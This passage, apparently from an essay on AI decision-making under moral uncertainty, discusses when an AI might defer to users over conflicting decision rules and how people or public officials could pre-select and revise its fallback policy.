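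The AI could reduce the burden by interrupting only when the rules disagree and the stakes are high. If expected choiceworthiness and worst-case choice both favour Z, and only "my favourite theory" favours X, it could choose Z and briefly mention the exception. But it would still have to decide which rules to consult. One rule listed in the *MET* prompt gives each theory a probability and picks the most probable answer. This is closer to "my favourite option" than to expected choiceworthiness, though a reader might think it weighs stakes. A user who saw only the rules' names could easily misunderstand what they disagreed about.

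When the AI can't reach anyone, such as during a fire, it has to use one of the other policies. Ruth could choose that policy in advance, after seeing how it would handle a few sample cases, and change it when she disagrees with the results. For a robot that serves a whole city, public officials would have to make that choice and be accountable for it.
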